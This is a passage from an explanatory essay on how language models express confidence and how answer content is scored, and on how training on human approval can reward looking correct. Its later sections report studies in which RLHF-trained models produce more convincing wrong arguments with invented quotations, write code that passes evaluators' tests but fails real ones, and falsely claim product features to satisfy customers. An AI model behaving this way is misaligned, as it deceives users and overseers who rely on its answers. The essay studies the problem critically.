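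Part of the problem may be how models turn probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event such as a flood. The models chose one of seven labels for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. These can differ, since a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of a flood is 50%. The models usually chose the same label when given the same numbers, but the labels did not reliably rise and fall with the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models summary figures instead of raw estimates did not solve the problem.

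The test itself may partly explain the poor result for certainty. Even the most scattered sets of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so labels such as "completely uncertain" hardly applied to any of them. The scoring still penalised models for leaving labels unused.

Developers could also correct the hedges after the model has answered. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that estimate using earlier answers known to be right or wrong, and have a model rewrite the answer with phrases that fit the adjusted figure. They allow for differences between readers, since one may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%. They report calibration improvements of up to 58%, but language models judged how confident each phrase sounds, so human readers may respond differently.

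### How readers take hedges

People respond to hedges. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search assistant. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree with the assistant less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

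Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, added a sentence of confidence or doubt to a model's reasoning. Their 68 participants each saw six answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a confident sentence, 91% when it ended with neither confidence nor doubt, and 84% when it ended with a doubtful sentence. A flaw in the reasoning, such as placing Miami in California, lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%, a smaller drop than the 12 points between confident and doubtful endings.

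The experiment can't show whether hedges help people reject wrong answers, because the researchers varied only the reasoning, and the answer about Miami was correct in every version. Anyone who rejected the answer because of the doubtful sentence made a mistake.

The effect of a hedge also depends on how common hedges are in a language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models to include a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty in each answer. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak ones like "I think". In English, 96% were moderate or strong.

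The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged openings more often in Japanese than in English.

Readers can reasonably discount a very common hedge, just as they can discount fluency when every answer is fluent. But readers who discount all hedges will also miss the justified ones. How much this matters depends on the model. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak, moderate or strong, so their hedges gave readers almost no help in finding errors. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 49% of its strongly worded answers.

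Rathi and colleagues also estimate how often people would rely on a wrong answer that GPT-4o had worded strongly. They multiply the rate at which people relied on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. This gives 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.7% for Japanese and 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.5% for English. No one observed these rates directly. The calculation combines reliance rates from geography trivia with error rates from exam questions, and it assumes that people rely on strong wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong.

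### Why matched wording helped in one study and not in another

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit from making the least confident explanations sound uncertain. These results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things.

Steyvers and colleagues' participants gave a probability, whereas Zhu and colleagues' raters gave a yes or no. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a right answer and 90% sure of a wrong one, and a hedge lowers her confidence in the wrong one to 70%. Her AUC rises from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). But she still accepts both answers, so a score based on yes-or-no judgements doesn't change. The exam answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues fit this account, since matched wording did not improve participants' choices there either.

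The raters also differed. Human readers without expertise have little besides the wording to judge by. Zhu and colleagues used language models, which can often recall a fact or redo arithmetic and so had less need for hints about confidence. The tasks added to this difference, because a rater can check the steps of a mathematical solution on the page but usually can't check the support for a trivia answer there.

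Hedges also can't carry more information than the confidence signal used to place them. The signals in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Zhu and colleagues found that hedging only the least confident explanations worked about as well as hedging all of them. This could be because their signal was poor at picking out wrong answers, or because the raters ignored the hedges. Zhu and colleagues changed only the tone of an explanation, while some of the unsure explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study also gave reasons for doubt.

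The difference between probabilities and yes-or-no judgements seems the most likely explanation, because it could produce both results even with the same readers and hedges. To test this, researchers could have people and language models rate the same answers, half to mathematics problems and half to unfamiliar factual questions. Each rater would give a probability and then accept or reject the answer. The reasoning would stay the same word for word, but some explanations would have no hedge, some would have hedges that followed the model's confidence, and some would have those same hedges shuffled at random among the answers. The researchers would set the cut-offs beforehand on other questions and run the test with both a strong and a weak confidence signal.

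Matched and shuffled hedges would sound equally cautious overall, so any advantage of the matched hedges would have to come from their placement. If matched hedges improved the probabilities but not the decisions, the choice of measure would explain the conflict. If they helped people but not language models, the type of rater would explain it, and if they helped only when the signal was strong, signal strength would explain it. The researchers could also let people choose a few answers to look up. If the hedges were useful, people would look up more of the wrong answers.

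## Measuring how much a text says

A model could hedge every claim accurately and still write an answer with almost no content, like Answer B about honey. A score can detect this fault only if it measures how much a text rules out.

### What a statement excludes

In a 1934 book on scientific method, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a statement has more content the more possibilities it rules out. "All planets move in circles" rules out more than "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is one kind of ellipse. It is also easier to refute, and astronomers refuted it. A statement with more content is less likely to be true by luck.

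Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap built a formal theory on the same idea in the early 1950s. One of their measures is:

information = −log₂(probability of the statement)

Information is measured in bits, and each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose a reader thinks honey's pH is equally likely to fall in any of eight bands, four acidic and four alkaline.

| Statement | Bands it leaves open | Probability | Information |
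|---|---|---|---|
| Honey is acidic or it isn't | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Honey is acidic | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Honey is in one particular band | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Honey is acidic and it isn't | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The information in independent claims adds up. If the reader also learns something about honey's water content that had a probability of 1 in 4, the total goes from 3 bits to 5. A claim that follows from an earlier one adds nothing, so a reader who already knows the exact band gains no information from "honey is acidic".

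The contradiction in the last row of the table poses a well-known problem. It excludes every possibility, so it has the most content, yet nobody can learn anything from it. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result and remarked that a contradiction asserts too much to be true. The philosopher Luciano Floridi later argued that only true content should count as information. Ordinary falsehoods cause a milder form of the problem. Answer C wrongly puts honey in an alkaline band but has 3 bits of content, the same as the right answer, so a measure of content needs a separate check on truth.

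The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. A beekeeper already knows that honey is acidic, so being told this gives her almost 0 bits. Bar-Hillel and Carnap avoided this by working with small artificial languages in which they could list every possible state of the world. Nobody can make such a list for an answer in ordinary English, so most practical scores count claims instead of measuring how much each one excludes.

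### Counting supported claims

Most claim-based scores follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, which are short sentences that each state one fact. "Honey is also acidic, at pH 3.2 to 4.5" becomes "honey is acidic" and "honey has a pH of 3.2 to 4.5".
2. In some versions, the model drops claims that are irrelevant or that no evidence could settle, such as opinions.
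3. A checker looks for evidence for each remaining claim, for example on Wikipedia or through a search engine.
4. The researchers count the supported and unsupported claims and turn the counts into a score.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. Models write biographies, and FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia and reports factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

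Precision takes no account of how many claims an answer makes. Jerry Wei and colleagues tried to fix this in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 subjects, and SAFE, a checker that runs Google searches for each claim. Their score, F1@K, combines precision with a kind of recall, where K is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want:

precision = supported claims ÷ all checked claims

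recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the honey example, suppose that a splitter finds five claims in Answer A and that the checker misses the evidence for one of them. Answer B makes one claim, that natural factors help honey to keep, and the checker supports it. A's precision is then 0.8 and B's is 1.0. If K is 5, A's recall is 4/5 and B's is 1/5, so their combined scores are 0.8 for A and 0.33 for B. Answer C would score 0 on both measures if the checker rejected all its claims.

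The table adds two more answers. One is Answer B plus four trivial truths: bees make honey, honey is a food, it tastes sweet, and shops sell it in jars. The other is the earlier long answer with 25 claims, five of them false.

| Answer | Precision | F1 at K = 1 | F1 at K = 5 | F1 at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 of 5 claims supported) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| B (1 of 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
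| B with four trivial truths (5 of 5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Long answer (20 of 25) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A model can raise its precision by making fewer and safer claims. FActScore's software includes an optional penalty for very short answers, but Answer B's precision itself is perfect. The premise that common scores miss empty text is therefore right about precision but only partly right about F1@K, which is much lower for B than for A unless K is too small.

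F1@K has the opposite weakness, because it rewards volume up to K. At K = 5, Answer B overtakes Answer A once B includes four statements that every reader already knows. The long answer also beats A, although it has five errors instead of at most one and takes far longer to check. Any K supported claims earn full recall, whether or not the reader needed them. The score also depends on the choice of K. Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64 and K = 178, and at K = 64 Answer A would score only 0.12. A K that high may suit a request for everything known about honey, but not someone who wants to know whether to throw out an old jar.

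VeriScore, which Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer introduced in 2024, extracts only claims that describe a specific event or state and that a search could verify. Many answers mix facts with advice, opinions and hypothetical cases, and a checker that looks for evidence for all of them will mark down text that was never meant as fact. If VeriScore skipped Answer B's one claim as too vague, B would have no supported claims, so its F1 would be 0 and its precision would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The restriction also lets a writer avoid the check by phrasing a claim as advice. For example, an extractor could skip "I would avoid filtered honey", which suggests much the same as Answer C's last claim.

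Also in 2024, Zhengping Jiang and colleagues showed that a model could inflate FActScore with obvious or repeated claims, and designed Core to counter this padding. Core is a filter that other scores can use after splitting an answer into claims and before checking them. It selects claims that do not repeat or imply one another, and favours those that would be hard to guess from knowing only what kind of thing the subject is. This applies part of Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory, since implied claims and near-certain ones carry little or no information. Core would remove the four trivial truths from Answer B and count honey's acidity only once in Answer A. It would be less useful against padding that is true and new but irrelevant, such as the Latin name of the honeybee.

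A score's name can also mislead. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called specificity for answers about natural hazards. Language models check whether retrieved research supports each claim's details about the hazard (weighted 0.6), location (0.2), timeline (0.1) and intensity (0.1). The average excludes any of these kinds of detail that the answer never mentions.

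Suppose one answer states only that wildfires threaten power lines, and the research supports this. It scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. A second answer also gives a location, a season and a flame height, and the research supports everything except the season. It scores (0.6 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1) ÷ 1 = 0.9, so the vaguer answer gets the higher specificity score. Shomee and colleagues exclude missing details so that rarely mentioned kinds of detail don't lower the score, but this makes the score a form of precision, and leaving details out can raise it.

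### Replacing doubtful details with general statements

When a model has low confidence in a detail, it can replace the detail with a more general claim instead of stating or deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calls this selective abstraction. The model writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland", "in Poland" and "in Europe". It then rates each version and keeps the most specific one above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. It joins the remaining claims into a new text.

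To measure how much information this loses, Goren and colleagues estimate how many things of the same kind a claim would fit:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that kind)

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The score is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Picking out one person from 12 million takes about 23.6 bits of information. "Born in London" provides 9.2 of those bits, or 39%, so it scores 0.39. "Born in England" scores 0.28.

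Wikidata covers mostly notable people and leaves out many facts about them, so its counts are only stand-ins for the real ones. Goren and colleagues compared 500 of the resulting values with estimates from an AI agent that could search the web. The correlation was 0.75, but the average difference was 0.135, which is larger than the gap between the values for London and England. Errors of that size matter less when a score adds up dozens of claims than when it compares two. The method also suits some claims better than others, because it's easier to count the people born in London than the things that fit "dissolved sugar makes most of that water unavailable to microbes".

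The researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 LongFact questions. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information that the new text retained. A smaller area under this curve means a better trade-off. On average, the area was 21% smaller for the biographies and 13% smaller for the LongFact questions than when doubtful claims were deleted. Compared with asking a model to revise each doubtful claim, it was 7% and 8% smaller, respectively.

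In one example, a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, 70% of the claims lacked support. With a threshold of 75, that share fell to 38% and the text kept 68% of its information. With a threshold of 98, the share fell to 17%, but the text kept only 18% of its information. A false birth date in August 1899 became "the 1890s", which is correct. But with the threshold at 75, the text still said that Cukor died in August 1993 at the age of 94, although he died in January 1983. With the threshold at 98, that sentence became "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult", even though the prompt included an instruction to leave out vague or tautological statements.

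Goren and colleagues also asked whether readers would prefer the more general answers. Three judges, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared 100 pairs without knowing which answer was which. A majority preferred the generalised answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21. The other 21 were ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority on 25.

GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, was an exception: the judges preferred its original answers in 12 of 20 pairs and the generalised ones in only 3. Yet on biographies, generalising improved on deletion by 36% for GPT-5.2, more than for any other model. Both results can hold because generalising a doubtful claim can be much better than deleting it and still worse than leaving a mostly correct answer alone. The judges often found GPT-5.2's two versions about equally accurate and preferred the one with more detail. Twenty pairs is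 a small sample, but the result suggests that generalising helps readers most when a model makes many mistakes.

### When is a retreat honest?

Google's Bard chatbot wrongly claimed in February 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Goren and colleagues point out that saying the telescope "has taken pictures" of such planets would have been true and still interesting. A writer who doubts that the pictures were the first can write just that the telescope took some, which drops the claim she can't support and still answers the question.

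Sometimes making an answer vaguer leaves nothing useful. Goren and colleagues also tried their method on a question from someone whose friend had not replied for three days after an argument. The original answer suggested that the friend might be upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 75, this became "may be experiencing an emotion". At 90, the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". The method allows these changes because each version is at least as likely to be true as the one before. But the person wanted to narrow down the explanations, and the last version fits all of them.

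Whether a general claim is honest also depends on why the writer made it general. Someone who has forgotten the pH of honey can honestly write "Honey is acidic", but the same sentence is evasive if the writer knows the pH and wants to avoid being wrong. The selection rule in selective abstraction suggests how an outsider could tell these cases apart. It keeps the most specific version of a claim that the model is confident enough about, so any version more general than that is unnecessarily vague. Answer B is roughly what would remain of Answer A if a model made every claim as general as possible, including those it had strong reason to believe.

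This test assumes that the model is less confident when it is wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, a right claim in a biography had higher confidence than a wrong one 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many correct details therefore become vague while some errors remain. In a small Qwen model's biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey, even a threshold of 99 left in the statement that he was the 14th pick in the 2009 draft, when he was the 7th.

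The same biography shows how a text can still mislead after a false claim is removed. The original falsely claimed that Heyward-Bey won the Biletnikoff Award, a prize for the best college receiver. The cautious version dropped this claim but still mentioned the award and explained that it "highlights the level of competition he faced". A checker that looks at one claim at a time could easily pass a sentence like that, but a reader might still conclude that he won the award.

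Readers usually can't tell when a writer has made a claim less specific to avoid being wrong. "Born in the 1890s" reads the same whether the writer was unsure of the year or thought it unimportant. If the writer added that they could not confirm the exact date, the reader would know what to look up. For high-stakes uses, Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers when the method has changed an answer.

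### Scoring text without checking facts

Fact-checking every claim is slow, so some researchers try to judge content from the text alone. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes text "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. One answer was low density, or little substance for the length, and the researchers grouped vagueness with it.

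They link density to two automatic measures. Token entropy measures how hard each next piece of text is to predict. Propositional idea density estimates the number of ideas per word by counting parts of speech such as verbs and adjectives. Both are poor guides to what a text rules out. A string of random words has high token entropy but no content. In Answer B, "impressive", "complex" and "natural" would each raise the idea count, though none rules out much.

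Using human judgement instead is also difficult. Three professional copy-editors marked problems in the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers. Their agreement on density was 0.55 by Gwet's AC1 and 0.17 by kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two measures adjust differently for how common a label is. Both figures would result if pairs of editors agreed on about 71% of the texts when chance alone would give about 65%. Shaib and colleagues consider AC1 more suitable here and call the density labels dependable, which seems generous given how close those percentages are.

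The editors agreed even less on whether a text was slop overall, with kappa between −0.12 and 0.11. Low density still helped predict their judgments of news articles. It was not a significant predictor for the short answers, which averaged 55 words and perhaps left little room for padding.

When the researchers gave GPT-5 the same guidelines as the editors, its verdicts on slop agreed with theirs no better than chance. When they asked it only to find low-density passages in news articles, 26% of the text it marked overlapped with the editors' passages, and it found only 8% of what the editors had marked.

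VEX-Bench, Huang and colleagues' misinformation test, comes closer to measuring whether a text can be checked. It rates articles for checkability from 1, for pure opinion or rhetoric, to 5, for text dense with claims that evidence could refute. A second 1-to-5 scale rates how hard an article is to verify. Someone could debunk an article rated 1 within a minute, while one rated 5 makes several claims that need an expert and may be impossible to settle. Raters judge both from the text alone.

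Answer B would probably score 1 or 2 for checkability, and Answers A and C would probably each score 4 or 5. The scale doesn't penalize Answer C for being false, which is reasonable if a separate check covers truth. It also measures checkability separately from cost. When scores were converted to percentages, two sets of fabricated articles scored 96% and 99% for checkability but 48% and 79% for cost.

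Two people rated 100 articles, and Huang and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2's instructions until its agreement with the two people's ratings reached at least 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was slightly lower for two other models given the same instructions without further adjustment. A fact-checking program more often failed to find enough evidence for articles rated harder to check, which suggests that these ratings bear some relation to real difficulty. This is better evidence than exists for the density measures, but it comes from invented news articles, which differ from a chat assistant's explanations.

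### Do models agree on how specific a text is?

Many of these scores come from a language model, so it matters whether another model would give the same result. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of managers at large American companies answering analysts' questions. The models received the same instructions, had no tools, and scored the transcripts on thirteen measures, two of which concerned specificity.

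For the better-defined measure, the models had to count specific terms in seven categories, including names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the total number of words. This measure produced the least agreement between models, although Boustanifar and Mansouri had expected it to produce the most. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the transcripts was 0.23, compared with 0.85 for how positive the managers sounded. Only 4% of the variation in the ratio came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and the rest came from the models.

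Boustanifar and Mansouri traced much of the disagreement to the models' word counts, which ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. According to its output, DeepSeek's model had divided the number of characters by 4.5. Using the true word counts raised the average correlation to 0.47. The remaining disagreement came from the specific terms the models identified. OpenAI's model found a median of 12 per transcript, while Google's found 100.

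The other measure was a general rating of how specific the managers' answers were. Models agreed on it more than on the ratio, with an average correlation between 0.32 and 0.76. Averaging the ratings from all seven models gave a fairly stable ranking of the transcripts, and the average correlated at 0.55 with a conventional software count of specific terms. A general rating averaged over several models thus seems more reliable than a count by one of them.

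The models' stated confidence did not show which scores to trust. The correlation averaged 0.52 across all the measures, but fell to 0.48 when both models were relatively confident and to 0.33 under the strictest definition of confidence.

These were cheap models from late 2025, and the transcripts averaged 3,900 words, which makes counting far harder than in a chat answer. Newer models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. Developers can avoid word-counting errors by using ordinary software, but judging what counts as specific is harder to automate. If two systems differ by a few points on a specificity score from a single model, another model might well reverse their order.

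### What these scores leave out

None of these scores measures how well a text explains anything. Claim-based scores start by splitting an explanation into separate facts, which removes the connections between them. Answer A explains why honey keeps by linking the water that sugar leaves available to the amount that microbes need. A list that gave the same water content and acidity, plus honey's density and colour, could score as well or better on F1@K without explaining how any of these facts matter.

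Goren and colleagues examined a different kind of link between claims. Among 619 claims in ten biographies, they found 114 cases where one claim needed another for context, such as which film a sentence was about. Their method left the dependent claim unclear in only four of these. Most facts in a biography stand on their own, so this result is a poor guide to explanations, which depend on the connections between their claims. One way to test those connections would be to ask readers to make predictions after reading an explanation. Someone who has understood Answer A should expect honey to keep less well after it takes up water, but nothing in Answer B would lead a reader to expect this.

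The scores also don't show how the difficulty of checking varies between readers. VEX-Bench gives each article one rating for how hard it is to check, from the point of view of someone screening news. But a cook needs far longer to check honey's water activity than a food laboratory with the right meter. Zhu and colleagues' score, error verifiability, does depend on who judges the answers, but it measures whether their judgements are correct, not how long they take. A score for the difficulty of checking would have to be defined for a particular kind of reader and include the time, tools and access that reader needs to check each claim.

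## How training on human approval rewards looking correct

RLHF raters who cannot check an answer judge it much as any other reader would, and training makes whatever they approve of more common. Certain conditions must also hold for RLHF to teach models to look right instead of being right. The conclusion that it does so is popular, but the best-known experiment supporting it had serious faults in its set-up.

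### From missed errors to rewarded errors

The argument assumes that raters approve some wrong answers because they miss the errors. The reader experiments support this, since participants often accepted half or more of the wrong answers they saw. The argument also requires raters to catch errors less often in some kinds of text than in others, because otherwise no style of wrong answer would have an advantage. This can happen even if raters are careful.

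The next premise is that the reward model reproduces the raters' approvals, mistakes included. Developers usually fit the reward model to the raters' comparisons with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73%. The comparisons don't include the raters' reasons. Raters might prefer answers with figures because such answers are more often right, or because figures look impressive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many scoring rules fit the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove the ambiguity.

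The last premise is that training makes high-scoring answers more common. That is its purpose, but how much more common they become depends on a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### What the training maximises

The standard objective is:

average score of the model's answers − β × drift from the starting model

In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer y:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x))

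Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, E is an average over prompts and answers, and R is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model favours answers that it used to give rarely. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. The model that maximises this objective follows a simple rule:

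new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose a model has two answers to a hard question and gives each half the time. One is polished but wrong, and raters catch the error 20% of the time, so they approve the answer 80% of the time. The other is plain but right, and they approve it 70% of the time. If the approval rates serve as scores, training makes the wrong answer e^(0.1 ÷ β) times as likely as the right one, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

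| Strength of the drift penalty (β) | Share of right answers | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 11.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 79.9% |

Approval rises by less than five points while accuracy falls sharply, so a developer who watched only approval would see a small, steady improvement. The values of β are illustrative, because real scores are not approval rates and because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

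This example forces a choice between polish and correctness, though, because the model cannot give an answer that is both polished and right. Suppose it can also give a polished right answer, which raters approve 90% of the time, and a plain wrong one, which they approve 30% of the time. If all four answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, training raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. It also raises the false acceptance rate from 55% to 80%, because almost all the remaining wrong answers are polished.

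So training on approval can make a model more accurate and its errors more convincing at the same time. Zhu and colleagues found that explanations were more persuasive after preference optimisation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Their results look more like this second example than the first. For accuracy to fall, convincing wrong answers must be easier for the model to produce than convincing right ones, and raters must be unable to tell them apart.

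### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real evaluators. The paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as right only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average). Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek Coder wrote the programs. Both were small open models with 7 billion parameters.

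For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained to match people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one was trained to match the preferences of people who compare answers on the website Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

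Then 35 experienced readers judged answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged programs. Both groups saw work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
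| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false acceptance rates cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

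The approval and error figures together show whether the extra approvals went to right or wrong outputs. An evaluator makes an error by approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one, so if the share of right outputs stayed the same, approvals of wrong outputs rose by half the sum of the increases in approval and error. With the task-specific reward model, that is (6.0 + 15.6) ÷ 2 = 10.8 points, as a share of all outputs. Total approval rose by only 6.0 points, so approvals of right outputs must have fallen by 4.8. In the other two settings, approvals of right outputs changed by a point or less. Practically all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs, and with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

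Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The outputs had changed. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending option A and end by defending B. After training, arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier version's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

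Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Repairing the question-answering task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on ICLR's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the flaw was much larger than readers of the original paper would have guessed. They had planned to build on the experiment, and when they re-ran its code, they found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

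The cause was in the code, which cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. In most cases, the model therefore could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could reward almost nothing except a convincing argument.

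Chandna and colleagues fixed the setting that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This result undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy flat, but it doesn't settle whether errors become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and ran no new study with people. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody measured how many of them an evaluator would catch. The example with four answers shows how accuracy and the false acceptance rate could both rise.

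The repair changed the model and prompts as well as the access to information, so Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts with the old gaps in information. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, disappeared. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but changing the model or prompts was enough to remove the reward hacking. This fits poorly with the claim in their summary that the missing information alone caused the reward hacking. Their definition also excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, though such a model could still mislead people.

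The programming result has less serious flaws. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read, but they did not re-run the training for this task.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They argued that human raters often have no time to read a long passage, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates real supervision, and that common training software also cuts long texts. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper mentioned none of this. The researchers' argument is reasonable for the reward model, since many raters do judge answers without reading the sources. It is much weaker for the model being trained, because a developer would have no reason to hide the passage from a model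 that has to answer questions about it.

The original experiment is therefore best read as a study of what human approval rewards when neither the model nor the reward model can know the right answer. Some real questions are like that, but the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% should not be used as an estimate for RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about the size of that incentive.

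### When the model has the facts

*Machine Bullshit* avoids the problem of missing information by giving an assistant the facts and comparing them with what it tells a customer. In a simulated shop, the customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table that lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or leaves it out. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

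| The assistant's table | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature left out | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating. This is strong evidence that training on approval can reward false claims when raters can't check them, but the case is extreme. A customer who could read the product's specifications would have caught many of the false claims, and training on her ratings would have produced a different assistant.

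The researchers also wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the facts or merely stopped reporting them. For this they devised the Bullshit Index, which compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief in each statement, as a probability from 0 to 1, and its explicit claim, which counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The formula for r is:

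r = (average belief when it claims "true" − average belief when it claims "false") ÷ standard deviation of beliefs × √(q × (1 − q))

where q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. Four invented models, all with the same beliefs about four statements, show how it behaves:

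| Model | Belief 0.9 | Belief 0.8 | Belief 0.2 | Belief 0.1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
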